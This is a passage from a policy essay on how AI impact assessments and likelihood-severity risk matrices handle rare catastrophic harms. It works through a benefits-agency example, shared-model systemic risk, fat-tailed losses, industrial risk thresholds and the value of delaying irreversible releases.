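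In the third stage, the deployer chooses measures, checks that they lower the rating, and monitors the system in use. Mantelero counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely. Compensation may also be necessary, but relying on it would mean accepting in advance that someone's rights will be harmed. He also wants deployers to consult the people affected, which the Act's recitals only suggest. Parliament had proposed giving representative bodies six weeks to respond.

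Mantelero would measure exposure by the share of a group that is affected. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, had proposed sorting harms by the number of people affected, with up to 10,000 in the lowest band. Mantelero objects that a health system could then discriminate against all 5,000 people with a rare disease and get the lowest score. His measure protects small groups, but it gives a harm that reaches all 5,000 members of one group the same exposure rating as a harm that reaches all five million members of another. The likelihood rating therefore leaves out the number of victims, which is what makes a harm catastrophic, and neither gravity nor effort clearly accounts for it.

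### A benefits agency ranks its claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 40,000 disability claims a year. It buys a program that uses a general-purpose model to read each claim and set its place in the queue. Officers still decide every claim, but they work from the top of the queue. The agency is a public body, and the vendor accepts that the program is high-risk, so the agency must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

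| Element | What the agency might write | Risk it captures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes | The program orders the queue and officers decide | Officers treat a low rank as a sign of a weak claim |
| (b) Period and frequency | Every working day for three years | One error repeats across thousands of claims |
| (c) People affected | Claimants and their dependants, especially people who apply in a second language | One group waits longer than others |
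| (d) Risks of harm | Months without income, unequal treatment, leaks of medical records | Debt, eviction, discrimination, loss of privacy |
| (e) Human oversight | Officers can reorder the queue and read a sample of low-ranked claims | Errors that nobody would notice from the ranking alone |
| (f) If risks materialise | Suspend the program, hear complaints, pay arrears | Harm that continues after the agency discovers it |

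Suppose a trial on old claims shows that the program puts 30% of valid claims from second-language applicants in the slowest part of the queue, against 5% of other valid claims. Using Mantelero's method, the experts might rate the probability of unequal treatment very high, because it has already happened in the trial, and the exposure medium, because most of the group is not affected. They might then rate the likelihood high. Gravity could be high for people with no other income. Effort might be medium, because the agency can pay arrears but cannot undo an eviction. The risk to the right to equal treatment would then be rated high, however well the agency protects its files. If officers read every claim in the slow part of the queue within two weeks, fewer people will be harmed, and the experts can lower the rating.

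The FRIA can capture some large and unlikely harms too. For example, the model's supplier might release an update that pushes thousands of urgent claims to the bottom of the queue overnight, and claimants who cannot afford food or heating might die. This harm fits (c) and (d) because the victims are claimants and it comes from the agency's own use of the system. It will appear in the assessment only if somebody at the agency thinks of it and does not dismiss it as unlikely. Element (b) would help, because a system that handles every claim every day can fail on every claim at once.

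The assessment does not cover the risk that someone will cause an outbreak with the same model's help. The attacker would use his own account, so the attack would not be part of the agency's processes under (a). The victims would not be affected by the agency's use "in the specific context", so (c) does not cover them and (d) does not cover risks to them. The agency could complete every element honestly and thoroughly without mentioning pathogens.

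The software company's Article 9 assessment would probably also omit the outbreak, because it concerns the program for ordering claims and the ways people might misuse it. If the agency had instead bought a general-purpose chatbot and turned it into a ranking tool, the agency would have become the provider and taken on the Article 9 duty. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to tell the agency about known limitations and failure modes, but under the 2026 amendments it does not have to if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The attacker's use of the model is a matter for the company that trained it, which has separate duties under Articles 51 to 55 if the model poses a systemic risk.

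## Can a deployer's assessment see a risk that comes from the model?

The benefits agency's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) misses the outbreak because the attacker did not need the agency, and a longer questionnaire would have missed it too. If the same is true of deployers generally, impact assessments exclude a large class of catastrophic risks by design. Several facts about deployers support that view, some much more strongly than others.

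### Harms without a deployer

Canada's questionnaire and the FRIA begin when an organisation decides to use a system for a particular job. Before then, the model's provider trains it, tests it, and may let its own staff use it for months. In that time a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model elsewhere without its safeguards. The model could also damage other people's computers during a test that went wrong. A provider that uses its own model to write software is a deployer in the everyday sense, but writing software is not one of the uses in Annex III, so the provider does not need a FRIA.

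No rewording of a deployer's form can reach these cases. Somebody else has to assess them, and earlier.

Deployers also get involved late in a model's development. Data & Society warns that an assessment's findings may be useless if the law requires it without considering when the system can still be changed. A council that licenses a finished model can reject it or limit how its staff use it, but it can't undo the training.

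Misuse by outsiders is a slightly weaker example of a risk that deployers cannot see. It is not part of any deployer's own use, and an attacker who spreads chemistry questions over a tutoring service, a coding assistant and a general chatbot may send each business only a few unremarkable ones. But a deployer can make misuse easier. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that one party's changes can weaken another party's safety measures. Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse certain chemistry questions, and a tutoring company instructs the model to answer every student fully. The company chose that instruction and could assess it. A duty on deployers could therefore cover the safeguards they loosen, but not the model's underlying capability.

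### Who is affected, and by what

An environmental assessor estimates how much of a pollutant will be in a river with and without the project. The difference is the impact. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes this comparison as common to many kinds of impact assessment. It works well when the project has a site. A benefits office can compare its claimants' waiting times with and without the software. It has no similar way to compare the world's exposure to pandemics with and without its licence to use the model, and the difference would be close to zero anyway, because the model would still exist without that licence.

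Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circular problem they call the "assessor's regress". An organisation assesses a system to find its harms. To know whether it has found them all, it would need a list of the harms, which it could get only by doing another assessment. In practice the organisation answers only for the impacts its own process can foresee. A deployer therefore meets its obligations even if its process never considers what the model can do outside the office.

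Their solution is for an outside body with real authority to decide what counts as enough, with help from many kinds of experts and the affected communities. They give particular weight to those communities, who know the harms they regularly encounter. That is good advice for benefits or policing, but it helps much less with a harm nobody has encountered, such as an engineered outbreak, because its future victims know no more about it than anyone else.

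Experts could fill part of the gap. Metcalf and colleagues explain that connecting a toxin in groundwater with a harm to children requires chemists who know how the toxin moves, clinicians who know what it does to the body, and psychologists who know how exposed children learn. Linking a language model to a pathogen in the same way would require biologists, security specialists and people who can test the model. A benefits office employs none of these experts and has little reason to hire them.

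An assessment of a company's role in mass violence can leave out most of the violence. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its role in Myanmar, after some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Consultants visited the country and interviewed about 60 people. Following the standard list of rights, they reported effects on security, privacy and freedom of expression, including the risk that accounts used to "incite violence" might stay online. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide only twice, both times in connection with what Facebook had done or could do to help. Facebook did remove accounts linked to the military, partly because of the assessment. This was one voluntary assessment, made after the event, but it is relevant to the FRIA, which also rates effects on rights. An assessor can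 record a threat to the right to security without recording how many people it threatens.

### What a deployer can find out

Deployers usually know little about the model. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) argues that assessment depends on expertise and information that only a system's creators have. He notes that public agencies often buy machine-learning systems without any say in the design or knowledge of it. Hiring a consultant may not help because, as Data & Society observes, assessors who cannot see the full specifications fall back on estimates and hypothetical models.

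Neumann and Singh find much the same problem further along the supply chain. A company may build a customer service chatbot from one firm's model, another firm's servers and its own database, and each party can generally inspect only the parts it manages. Audits of the finished application therefore tend to treat the model as a black box, so an auditor may notice that something went wrong without learning why. Publishing the model's weights solves only part of the problem, because the software around the model can stay hidden.

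Selbst thinks impact assessment is most useful where a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, where the people with the knowledge have too little incentive to investigate, and where the public cannot find out by other means. The catastrophic risks of a new model fit that description reasonably well. Selbst would require the system's creator to do the assessment, though he expects creators to do it imperfectly because firms will try to limit their liability and protect their profits. The structural argument therefore counts against having deployers do the assessment, but hardly against impact assessment itself. Some laws already require developers of the most capable models to assess them.

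### Ten thousand forms and one flaw

Suppose 10,000 organisations use systems built on the same model, and the model has a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of affecting all of them at once. Each organisation would lose $1 million. If each fills in its assessment form correctly, it will report an expected loss of 0.001 × $1 million, or $1,000 a year, which most organisations would readily accept. None of the forms would show that the same event would cost the organisations $10 billion in total.

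Adding up the forms would not show a regulator whether the organisations share a single flaw. The total of 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million a year, is correct, but it would be the same if each organisation had its own separate flaw with the same odds and cost.

| | 10,000 separate flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on each form | $1,000 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Expected loss for all deployers | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
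| A typical year | About 10 deployers lose $1 million each | Nobody loses anything |
| Chance of a $10 billion loss in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| A typical decade | About 100 failures | No failures (99% likely) |

If the deployers' systems have separate flaws, the chance that more than 30 deployers fail in one year is less than one in ten million. Insurers could price the losses, and after a few years everybody would know roughly how often these systems fail. If the systems share a flaw, the most likely outcome after ten years is that no deployer has failed. To tell the two situations apart, the regulator needs to know which deployers depend on the same model, which expected losses don't show.

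A loss of $10 billion is below the hundreds of billions that count as catastrophic here. If each deployer stood to lose $20 million instead, the event would cost $200 billion and each form would show $20,000. Deaths add up the same way. If 1,000 hospitals relied on one model and a bad update led to three deaths in each, every hospital would have had a serious incident, and 3,000 people would have died across the country.

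The expected loss is $10 million a year in either case, so the deployers as a group have the same reason to prevent it. However, an organisation can pay to fix its own flaw, while only the provider can repair a flaw in the shared model. A $5 million repair would be well worth it to the group in the first year, but no single deployer would pay more than about $1,000 towards it.

When many deployers fail together, the harm may also be greater than the sum of the harms from each failing alone. If one bank's payment system fails, its customers can use another bank, but they have no alternative if every bank's system fails at once. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, make such collective harm one of their criteria for systemic risk. They describe how one model used in hundreds of applications becomes a single point of failure, so that a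 biased model, for example, distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Buying from different suppliers only partly protects against this, because models trained on similar data or with similar designs can also fail together. Trading programs built on such models might all sell at the same time.

Financial regulators faced this problem much earlier. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk, meaning the breakdown of a whole financial system, to research on episodes such as the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined the term in law and gave a separate board the job of monitoring the financial system as a whole. Banks still assess their own loans, and another body considers what happens if many of them fail at once. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" only to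 the most advanced models, because an older, less capable model can also cause widespread harm. Such a model could be used in 10,000 systems without its provider having to assess what they have in common.

### Harms that build up between components

A shared flaw can at least be traced to one component, but Neumann and Singh are more concerned with effects that arise only when components are combined. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another, bought from a different firm, classifies the case as a crisis. The language model then writes a response suited to a crisis. Although each component worked roughly as its makers intended, the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was only having a bad afternoon.

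They call this accumulation a cascade, and borrow another researcher's comparison to a spoiled soup in which nobody can identify the bad ingredient. AI agents make the problem harder, because an agent may choose its tools while it works. A deployer could then assess one chain of components in March and be running a different one in June.

The paper uses the chatbot as an illustration and reports no measurements of its own, but it cites evidence that performance degrades when developers connect small models in sequence. Hacker and colleagues describe a real case of harm from a combination. The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X, which gave the images an audience. Neither case is close to a catastrophe, but they support the more limited claim that testing each part separately can miss what the parts do together.

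Neumann and Singh criticise tests of models in isolation as much as audits of finished applications, which weakens the case for leaving everything to the provider. Even a provider that tests its model carefully before release doesn't know which database a customer will attach to it, or which instructions will override the provider's own.

### What deployers know

Some catastrophic risks depend mainly on the setting. An electricity company that uses AI to control part of the grid knows which hospitals are on which line, how long their generators last, and whether engineers can still switch the network by hand. The provider of the underlying model may not know that its product is in a control room. The company's assessment could describe a failure that kills thousands, because the victims would be its own customers and the failure would come from its own use. Article 27 leaves out critical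 infrastructure, but legislators chose that exclusion and could reverse it without redesigning the assessment.

Public buyers can also get information that a small firm can't. The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal relied on agencies' purchasing rules to make vendors open their systems to scrutiny. A government that buys for dozens of departments could refuse to sign until a provider disclosed its safety test results. It could also require the provider to report serious flaws to every department at once, which would do more about the shared flaw than separate assessments by each deployer, however careful.

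However, the buyer can only obtain information that the provider has, and perhaps nobody knows the full range of a new model's abilities. A buyer also bargains on behalf of its own clients. A housing department might press hard on errors in tenancy decisions but have no particular reason to use its leverage on pathogen risks.

Governments could deal with part of the aggregation problem using records they already keep. Helsinki and Amsterdam have public registers of the algorithms in their services, as Metcalf and colleagues note, and Canada publishes its completed questionnaires. If every entry named the underlying model and its version, an official could count how many services would stop, or go wrong in the same way, on the same day if that model failed. This would be cheap, but it would cover only public bodies and would not show how likely the model is to fail.

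### Catastrophe through ordinary uses

Most of the argument so far assumes a sudden event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* separates such "decisive" disasters from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative disaster, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and lost trust in institutions, wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks until it collapses under an event it would once have survived. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a related path. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI supplies more of the work, that need shrinks, and people could lose control over their institutions without any AI system trying to take it.

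Both are arguments about what could happen, and neither includes a measured rate. The outcome depends largely on whether institutions would notice and reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, because voting, striking and refusing to buy depend on the human participation that AI would be replacing. A more optimistic reader could point out that governments have taken work back from failed computer systems.

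If the paths are real, they run through the decisions that deployers assess. The Canadian rules require a ministry that automates its claims processing to record how far the system takes over from officials, and the European rules require it to record how people will oversee the system. A provider's test for dangerous capabilities would not show either.

Assessing systems one at a time can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose officials in a ministry decide every claim, and over ten years the ministry introduces ten systems, each of which takes over 5% of the original caseload. Each assessment treats the earlier systems as part of the baseline, so it reports only a modest change. After the tenth, officials decide half of the claims, and nobody has assessed the combined effect. In Canada each system might score at Level II, where the rules allow the system to make the final decision, so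 the requirement for a human decision at higher levels would never apply.

A fixed baseline would correct this. The ministry could compare each new system with how things stood in the first year and report three figures that only the deployer has: how many claims officials still decide, how often they overrule the software, and how many of them could do the work if the software stopped.

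## What does likelihood-severity scoring do to rare, extreme harms?

An assessor who thinks of a mass-casualty harm still has to rate it, usually by its likelihood and severity. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. The assessor picks a band on each side and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. The organisation then deals with the highest-rated harms first and accepts those below some cut-off.

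Mantelero's method for the FRIA uses four-by-four grids. The EU's data protection regulation also calls for organisations to judge risks by likelihood and severity, and many use a small grid to do so. Company templates often follow published standards. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that these standards encouraged many organisations and consultants to adopt matrices. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models also accepts a matrix, and one of its examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Canada's questionnaire instead adds points and has no likelihood scale.

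### Two harms on one grid

The grid below has five likelihood bands and five severity bands, all made up for illustration. The rating is the likelihood score times the severity score.

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Minor injuries |
| 2 | 1% to under 5% | Serious injuries |
| 3 | 5% to under 20% | 1 to 9 deaths |
| 4 | 20% to under 50% | 10 to 99 deaths |
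| 5 | 50% or more | 100 deaths or more |

Harm A has a 50% chance each year of killing one person. Harm B has a 0.5% chance each year of killing 100,000 people.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score × severity score | 5 × 3 | 1 × 5 |
| Rating | 15 | 5 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.5 | 500 |

Harm A gets three times the rating of Harm B, although B's expected death toll is a thousand times larger.

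An organisation that accepts any rating of 5 or less would accept Harm B and every other harm with a yearly chance below 1%, however many people it might kill, because the highest possible rating in that band is 1 × 5. Harm B would outrank Harm A on this grid only if its yearly chance reached 20%, which means an average of 20,000 deaths a year.

### Where the errors come from

The scores only show order, like places in a race. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such numbers can be ranked but not validly multiplied, because the gaps between them have no fixed size. On the grid above, going from one death to 100,000 raises the severity score only from 3 to 5.

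Most of the problems with scoring extreme harms come from the highest severity band and the lowest likelihood band, which group very different risks together. "100 deaths or more" covers both a train crash and human extinction, and "below 1%" covers both one chance in 200 and one in a billion. Cox calls this range compression. He calculates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, used a severity scale designed for catastrophes, but the highest of its five steps began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. An event that killed two million people would therefore get the same severity score as one that killed everybody.

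Ratings also depend on where the designer drew the lines between bands. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of Harm A from 50% to 49% saves an average of one life a century, but it lowers the rating from 15 to 12. Another that cuts the yearly chance of Harm B from 0.5% to 0.005% prevents an average of 495 deaths a year, but the rating stays at 5. A manager whose job is to lower ratings would pay for the first safeguard. Cox adds that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a band is partly a matter of judgment.

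The errors can also favour rarer harms. In an example of Cox's that Krisper repeats, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency score, so the weekly leak would rank higher because it spills more each time. Yet the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox writes that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likely harms are small and unlikely ones are large, because people would make better decisions by choosing at random. This can happen with a two-by-two grid that divides likelihoods at 50% and losses at $50 million. The grid rates a harm low if it falls below both lines and medium if it falls above only one.

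| Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

Anyone who followed these ratings would deal with the most damaging harm last. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which discusses Cox's paper, notes that such mixtures of risks are quite common. AI risks seem to be one too, ranging from wrongful refusals to engineered outbreaks.

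Better bands would remove much of the problem. If each band covers values ten times higher than the one below, adding the two scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the real numbers. With five likelihood bands starting at one in 100,000 and six severity bands running from "1 to 9 deaths" to "100,000 or more", Harm A scores 5 + 1 = 6 and Harm B scores 3 + 6 = 9, so Harm B correctly ranks higher. Carmakers already add scores on similar scales, as Krisper describes. But the assessor would have to decide whether an event that has never happened has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

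Krisper would abandon matrices and have assessors estimate ranges of real values. Cox asks only that assessors use matrices cautiously and clearly explain the judgments behind each rating. A coarse scale may still be the best available option for some harms to rights, since Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination is hard to capture in clear estimates of any kind.

### Expected loss and fat tails

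Multiplying actual probabilities by actual numbers of deaths ranks Harms A and B correctly. Harm B has the higher expected death toll, and this ranking holds unless Harm B's yearly probability falls below one in 200,000.

Expected loss is much less useful for deciding how much to spend. If nine experts put the yearly chance of Harm B at 0.005% and a tenth puts it at 5%, the nine each expect 5 deaths a year, the tenth expects 5,000, and the average is about 505. Almost all of that comes from the tenth expert's guess. If she agreed with the others, the estimate would fall to 5.

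Scoring is also difficult when harms have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that the chance of an event falls only slowly as its size grows. Human height has a thin tail, since a few people are taller than two metres but nobody is taller than four. Deaths in wars and pandemics have a fat tail, so the largest events can kill more people than all the smaller ones combined.

The next table starts with a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 100 people. It then adds events that kill 1,000, 10,000 and so on up to a billion, and varies how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises.

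| Each tenfold larger event is | Expected deaths a year from 100-death events | Expected deaths a year from billion-death events | Total for all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1.1 |
| 10 times rarer | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 times rarer | 1 | 128 | 255 |

In the last row, half of the expected deaths come from an event with a yearly chance of about one in eight million, and no historical record could confirm a probability that small. An analyst who stopped counting at 100,000 deaths would get 15 expected deaths instead of 255.

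In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman formalized a similar worry about climate change in what he called the "dismal theorem". Scientists have limited data on how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they cannot rule out extreme warming, and Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can leave a fat tail. He also made the common economic assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks. The expected loss has no upper limit, and a cost-benefit analysis would favor giving up almost everything today to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that the analysis depends heavily on how the analyst treats the worst outcomes, about which there is little evidence.

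The economist William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Robert Pindyck, another economist, pointed out that the infinite result disappears if there is any limit on how much a further loss can matter to someone. People can also learn and change course before the worst happens. And society can't spend an unlimited share of its income on preventing climate change, pandemics and asteroid strikes all at once.

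These objections are stronger against the infinite answer than against the underlying worry. An AI disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so the expected toll is finite, but in the table it still depends mostly on where the counting stops. AI analysts also have less basis for their estimates than climate scientists do. *Dark Speculation* (2025) separates the frequency of AI disasters from their size, and observes that most other kinds of catastrophe have established physical or ecological models that can be used to make statistical predictions.

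### How hazardous industries set limits

Regulators of dangerous industries seldom rely on a single figure for expected harm when people could die. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed industries including aviation, nuclear power and shipping, and found that regulators much more often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

A frequency-severity curve, often called an F-N curve, shows these limits on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least N people. The regulator draws a line that slopes downwards, so larger accidents must be rarer, and the operator's curve has to stay below it. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployers, a similar curve for financial losses would drop almost to zero beyond $30 million if the deployers had separate flaws, but stay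 level up to $10 billion if they all shared one flaw.

Countries and industries disagree widely about how frequent a deadly accident can be before it is unacceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British safety regulators treated one in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, and the Swiss environment office did the same with one in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations. Harm B's likelihood of 0.5% a year is 50 times the British figure, and Harm B involves 100 times as many deaths.

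Individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, has a separate limit from societal risk, which concerns single events that kill many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set the individual limit at one in a million a year. If Harm B could strike anyone in the world, each person's yearly risk would be about one in 16 million, well within that limit, so only a societal limit would rule it out.

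Harm A could fail the individual test if few people are exposed to it. If 1,000 people are exposed, each has a one in 2,000 chance of dying each year, which is above the one in 10,000 that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. If a million people are exposed, each person's annual chance is one in two million, which those regulators would call "broadly acceptable".

Many industries set two limits on tolerable risk. Above the upper limit, the operator may not go ahead, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk. Below the lower limit, it need do nothing more. In between, it must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this phrase is vague and the rule can discourage innovation. Still, the upper limit rules out risks that a plain cost-benefit test could approve if the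 benefits were large enough.

Whoever sets a risk limit also has to decide which deaths count. US nuclear rules cover people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need no geographical boundary, because a cyberattack can hit any connected system. Counting only deaths within one year would fit the business calendar, but it could leave out deaths from biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

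### Thresholds based on severity alone

Some rules ignore likelihood once a harm is bad enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable and prohibit their source instead of managing it. The designer of a risk matrix can do something similar by marking every cell in the top severity band "unacceptable". On the five-by-five grid, Harm B would then need attention despite its rating of 5.

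A rule like this needs severity bands that go high enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a graded scale with steps such as 0 to 10 and 11 to 100 deaths, and gives 10 to 10 million deaths as an example range.

Likelihood is hard to remove completely, though. Someone with enough imagination can connect almost any software to a war, so an assessor who had to treat every such scenario as unacceptable would reject almost everything. Someone must therefore decide which scenarios are credible, and that is a rough judgment of likelihood. A severity threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for closer investigation than as an automatic ban. The organisation would investigate any credible route to mass deaths before agreeing on its probability, and could not dismiss it just because someone guessed that the probability was low.

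### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set risk thresholds in advance, defined as limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a specified number of percentage points. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon.

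Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set its risk thresholds and then work out how a model's abilities could lead to deaths or damage. From this it can estimate the ability at which the risk would become too high, and set its capability threshold there. When deciding about a particular model, the company should rely mainly on the capability threshold, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it might kill. The risk estimate should inform the decision but not determine it. Koessler and colleagues would give it more weight if estimates became more reliable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

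Unlike a capability threshold chosen on its own, this approach lets a company measure cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units and keeps it from deciding that a risk is acceptable only after seeing the results. It also makes the company consider likelihood, which companies had mostly neglected. Koessler and colleagues warn that considering only whether a catastrophe is possible can make thresholds too strict, whereas the grid treated Harm B too leniently.

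The main objection is that the estimates are poor, especially for rare events and for dangers nobody has thought of. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low number. Koessler and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could reduce this bias, or that separate assessors could each estimate one step of an attack. There is also no agreed baseline for comparison. If each company compares its model with what competitors are expected to release, all of them can use the others' expected releases to justify recklessness.

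Later work has mostly supported the idea but found little sign of it in practice. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also recommends that regulators set a limit on probability times severity through a democratic process, and reports that no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's safety policy 0% on quantitative risk tolerance because the policy mentioned only "severe harm" without defining it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and finds that no major jurisdiction has set any. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often omit the safety margins that the EU code requires to account for testing errors.

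In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from each way of misusing a model. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. With made-up figures, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $5 million in damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a model raises these to 1,500 attempts and a 3% success rate, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The researchers then adjust for how widely the company releases the model.

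For cybercrime, they could start from an outside estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they chose many of the other values themselves as illustrations. For biological attacks, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. So the method gave figures for cybercrime, which is already common, but none for biological attacks, the harm closest to Harm B. Even with good data, the method would produce only an expected total, so a regulator would still need to set limits for events of several sizes.

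Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, explain why the nuclear and aerospace methods do not transfer easily. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate each one, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, which people can use for anything. The EU code tells providers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are.

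## How much do irreversibility and duration count?

A risk matrix rates a harm's likelihood and severity, usually without separating reversible harms from irreversible ones. A benefits office that underpays a claimant can send the missing money once it finds the error. But nobody can bring back people killed by an engineered virus, and a company cannot recall a model's weights after others have copied them.

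Irreversibility is different from duration. A claimant might suffer for ten years because nobody checks his file, even though an official could have ended the harm in an afternoon. An outbreak might be over in months, but the deaths it causes can't be reversed.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. The owner can wait and build next year, but cannot get the wilderness back after building. The economists showed that an owner who compares only the average costs and benefits will build too often, because that comparison ignores what the owner might learn by waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives "option value."

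Suppose a company can publish its model's weights today. It sees a 90% chance that publication will do no serious harm and will bring $100 million in benefits, and a 10% chance that criminals will use the model in a way that costs $800 million. It could instead run the model on its own servers for a year, which would give up $20 million of the benefits. In the simplest case, that year would reveal whether the model is dangerous before anyone gets hurt.

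| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to recall the weights | +$100 million | −$800 million | +$10 million |
| Publish now, if the company could recall the weights after $50 million of damage | +$100 million | −$50 million | +$85 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only if harmless | +$80 million | 0 | +$72 million |

Publishing now gains $10 million on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting gains $72 million. If the company could recall the weights, publishing at once would be better. The chance that the model is dangerous is 10% in every row, so the right choice depends on whether the company can undo a mistaken release.

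Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something. In this example, it beats publishing as long as the year has at least a 23% chance of exposing a dangerous model. If the company learned nothing during the year, publishing late would lose $8 million on average. So the argument works well for dangers that testing can expose. It is weaker for very rare events, since a year without incidents reveals little about them.

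### When delay is permanent too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), applied option value to regulation. He argued that regulators should sometimes pay extra to keep a choice open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. But he found the word "irreversible" ambiguous. Every act is literally irreversible because the time spent on it can't be recovered, so the idea is useful only when reversing a decision would be impossible or very expensive. People also use the word for the loss of something unique, such as a species, that money can't replace.

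The main difficulty Sunstein raises is that precautions can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country that spends heavily on cutting emissions cannot get that money back either. If a regulator holds back a new drug for another year of study, patients may die waiting for it. A rule based only on avoiding irreversible harm would therefore forbid both taking a precaution and not taking it. The regulator has to compare what would be permanently lost under each choice and how likely each loss is.

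An assessment should record the harm of waiting as well as the harm of going ahead, though the two aren't equal. A year's delay usually means losing a year of benefits, including any lives the product would have saved in that time, whereas a large enough disaster could mean losing the benefits of every later year too.

Officials completing Canada's questionnaire must state the consequence of not deploying the system. Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which sorts Employment Insurance recalculations, and the immigration department, IRCC, which sorts work permits, both answered that they could not otherwise deliver the service in a timely or efficient way. Oddly, that answer added two points to each raw impact score, so the harm from delay made the projects look riskier. The points may reflect how much a department would depend on the system. Officials can describe trade-offs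 in an unscored text box, where ESDC wrote that there were no trade-offs.

### Six points out of 169

On the Canadian form, officials answer two questions about permanence, each with four possible answers. The table combines these with the level descriptions in Appendix B of the directive, as amended in 2023.

| Points | Are the impacts reversible? | How long could they last? | Matching level in Appendix B |
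|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible | Most likely brief | I: "reversible and brief" |
| 2 | Likely reversible | Months, perhaps longer for some | II: "likely reversible and short-term" |
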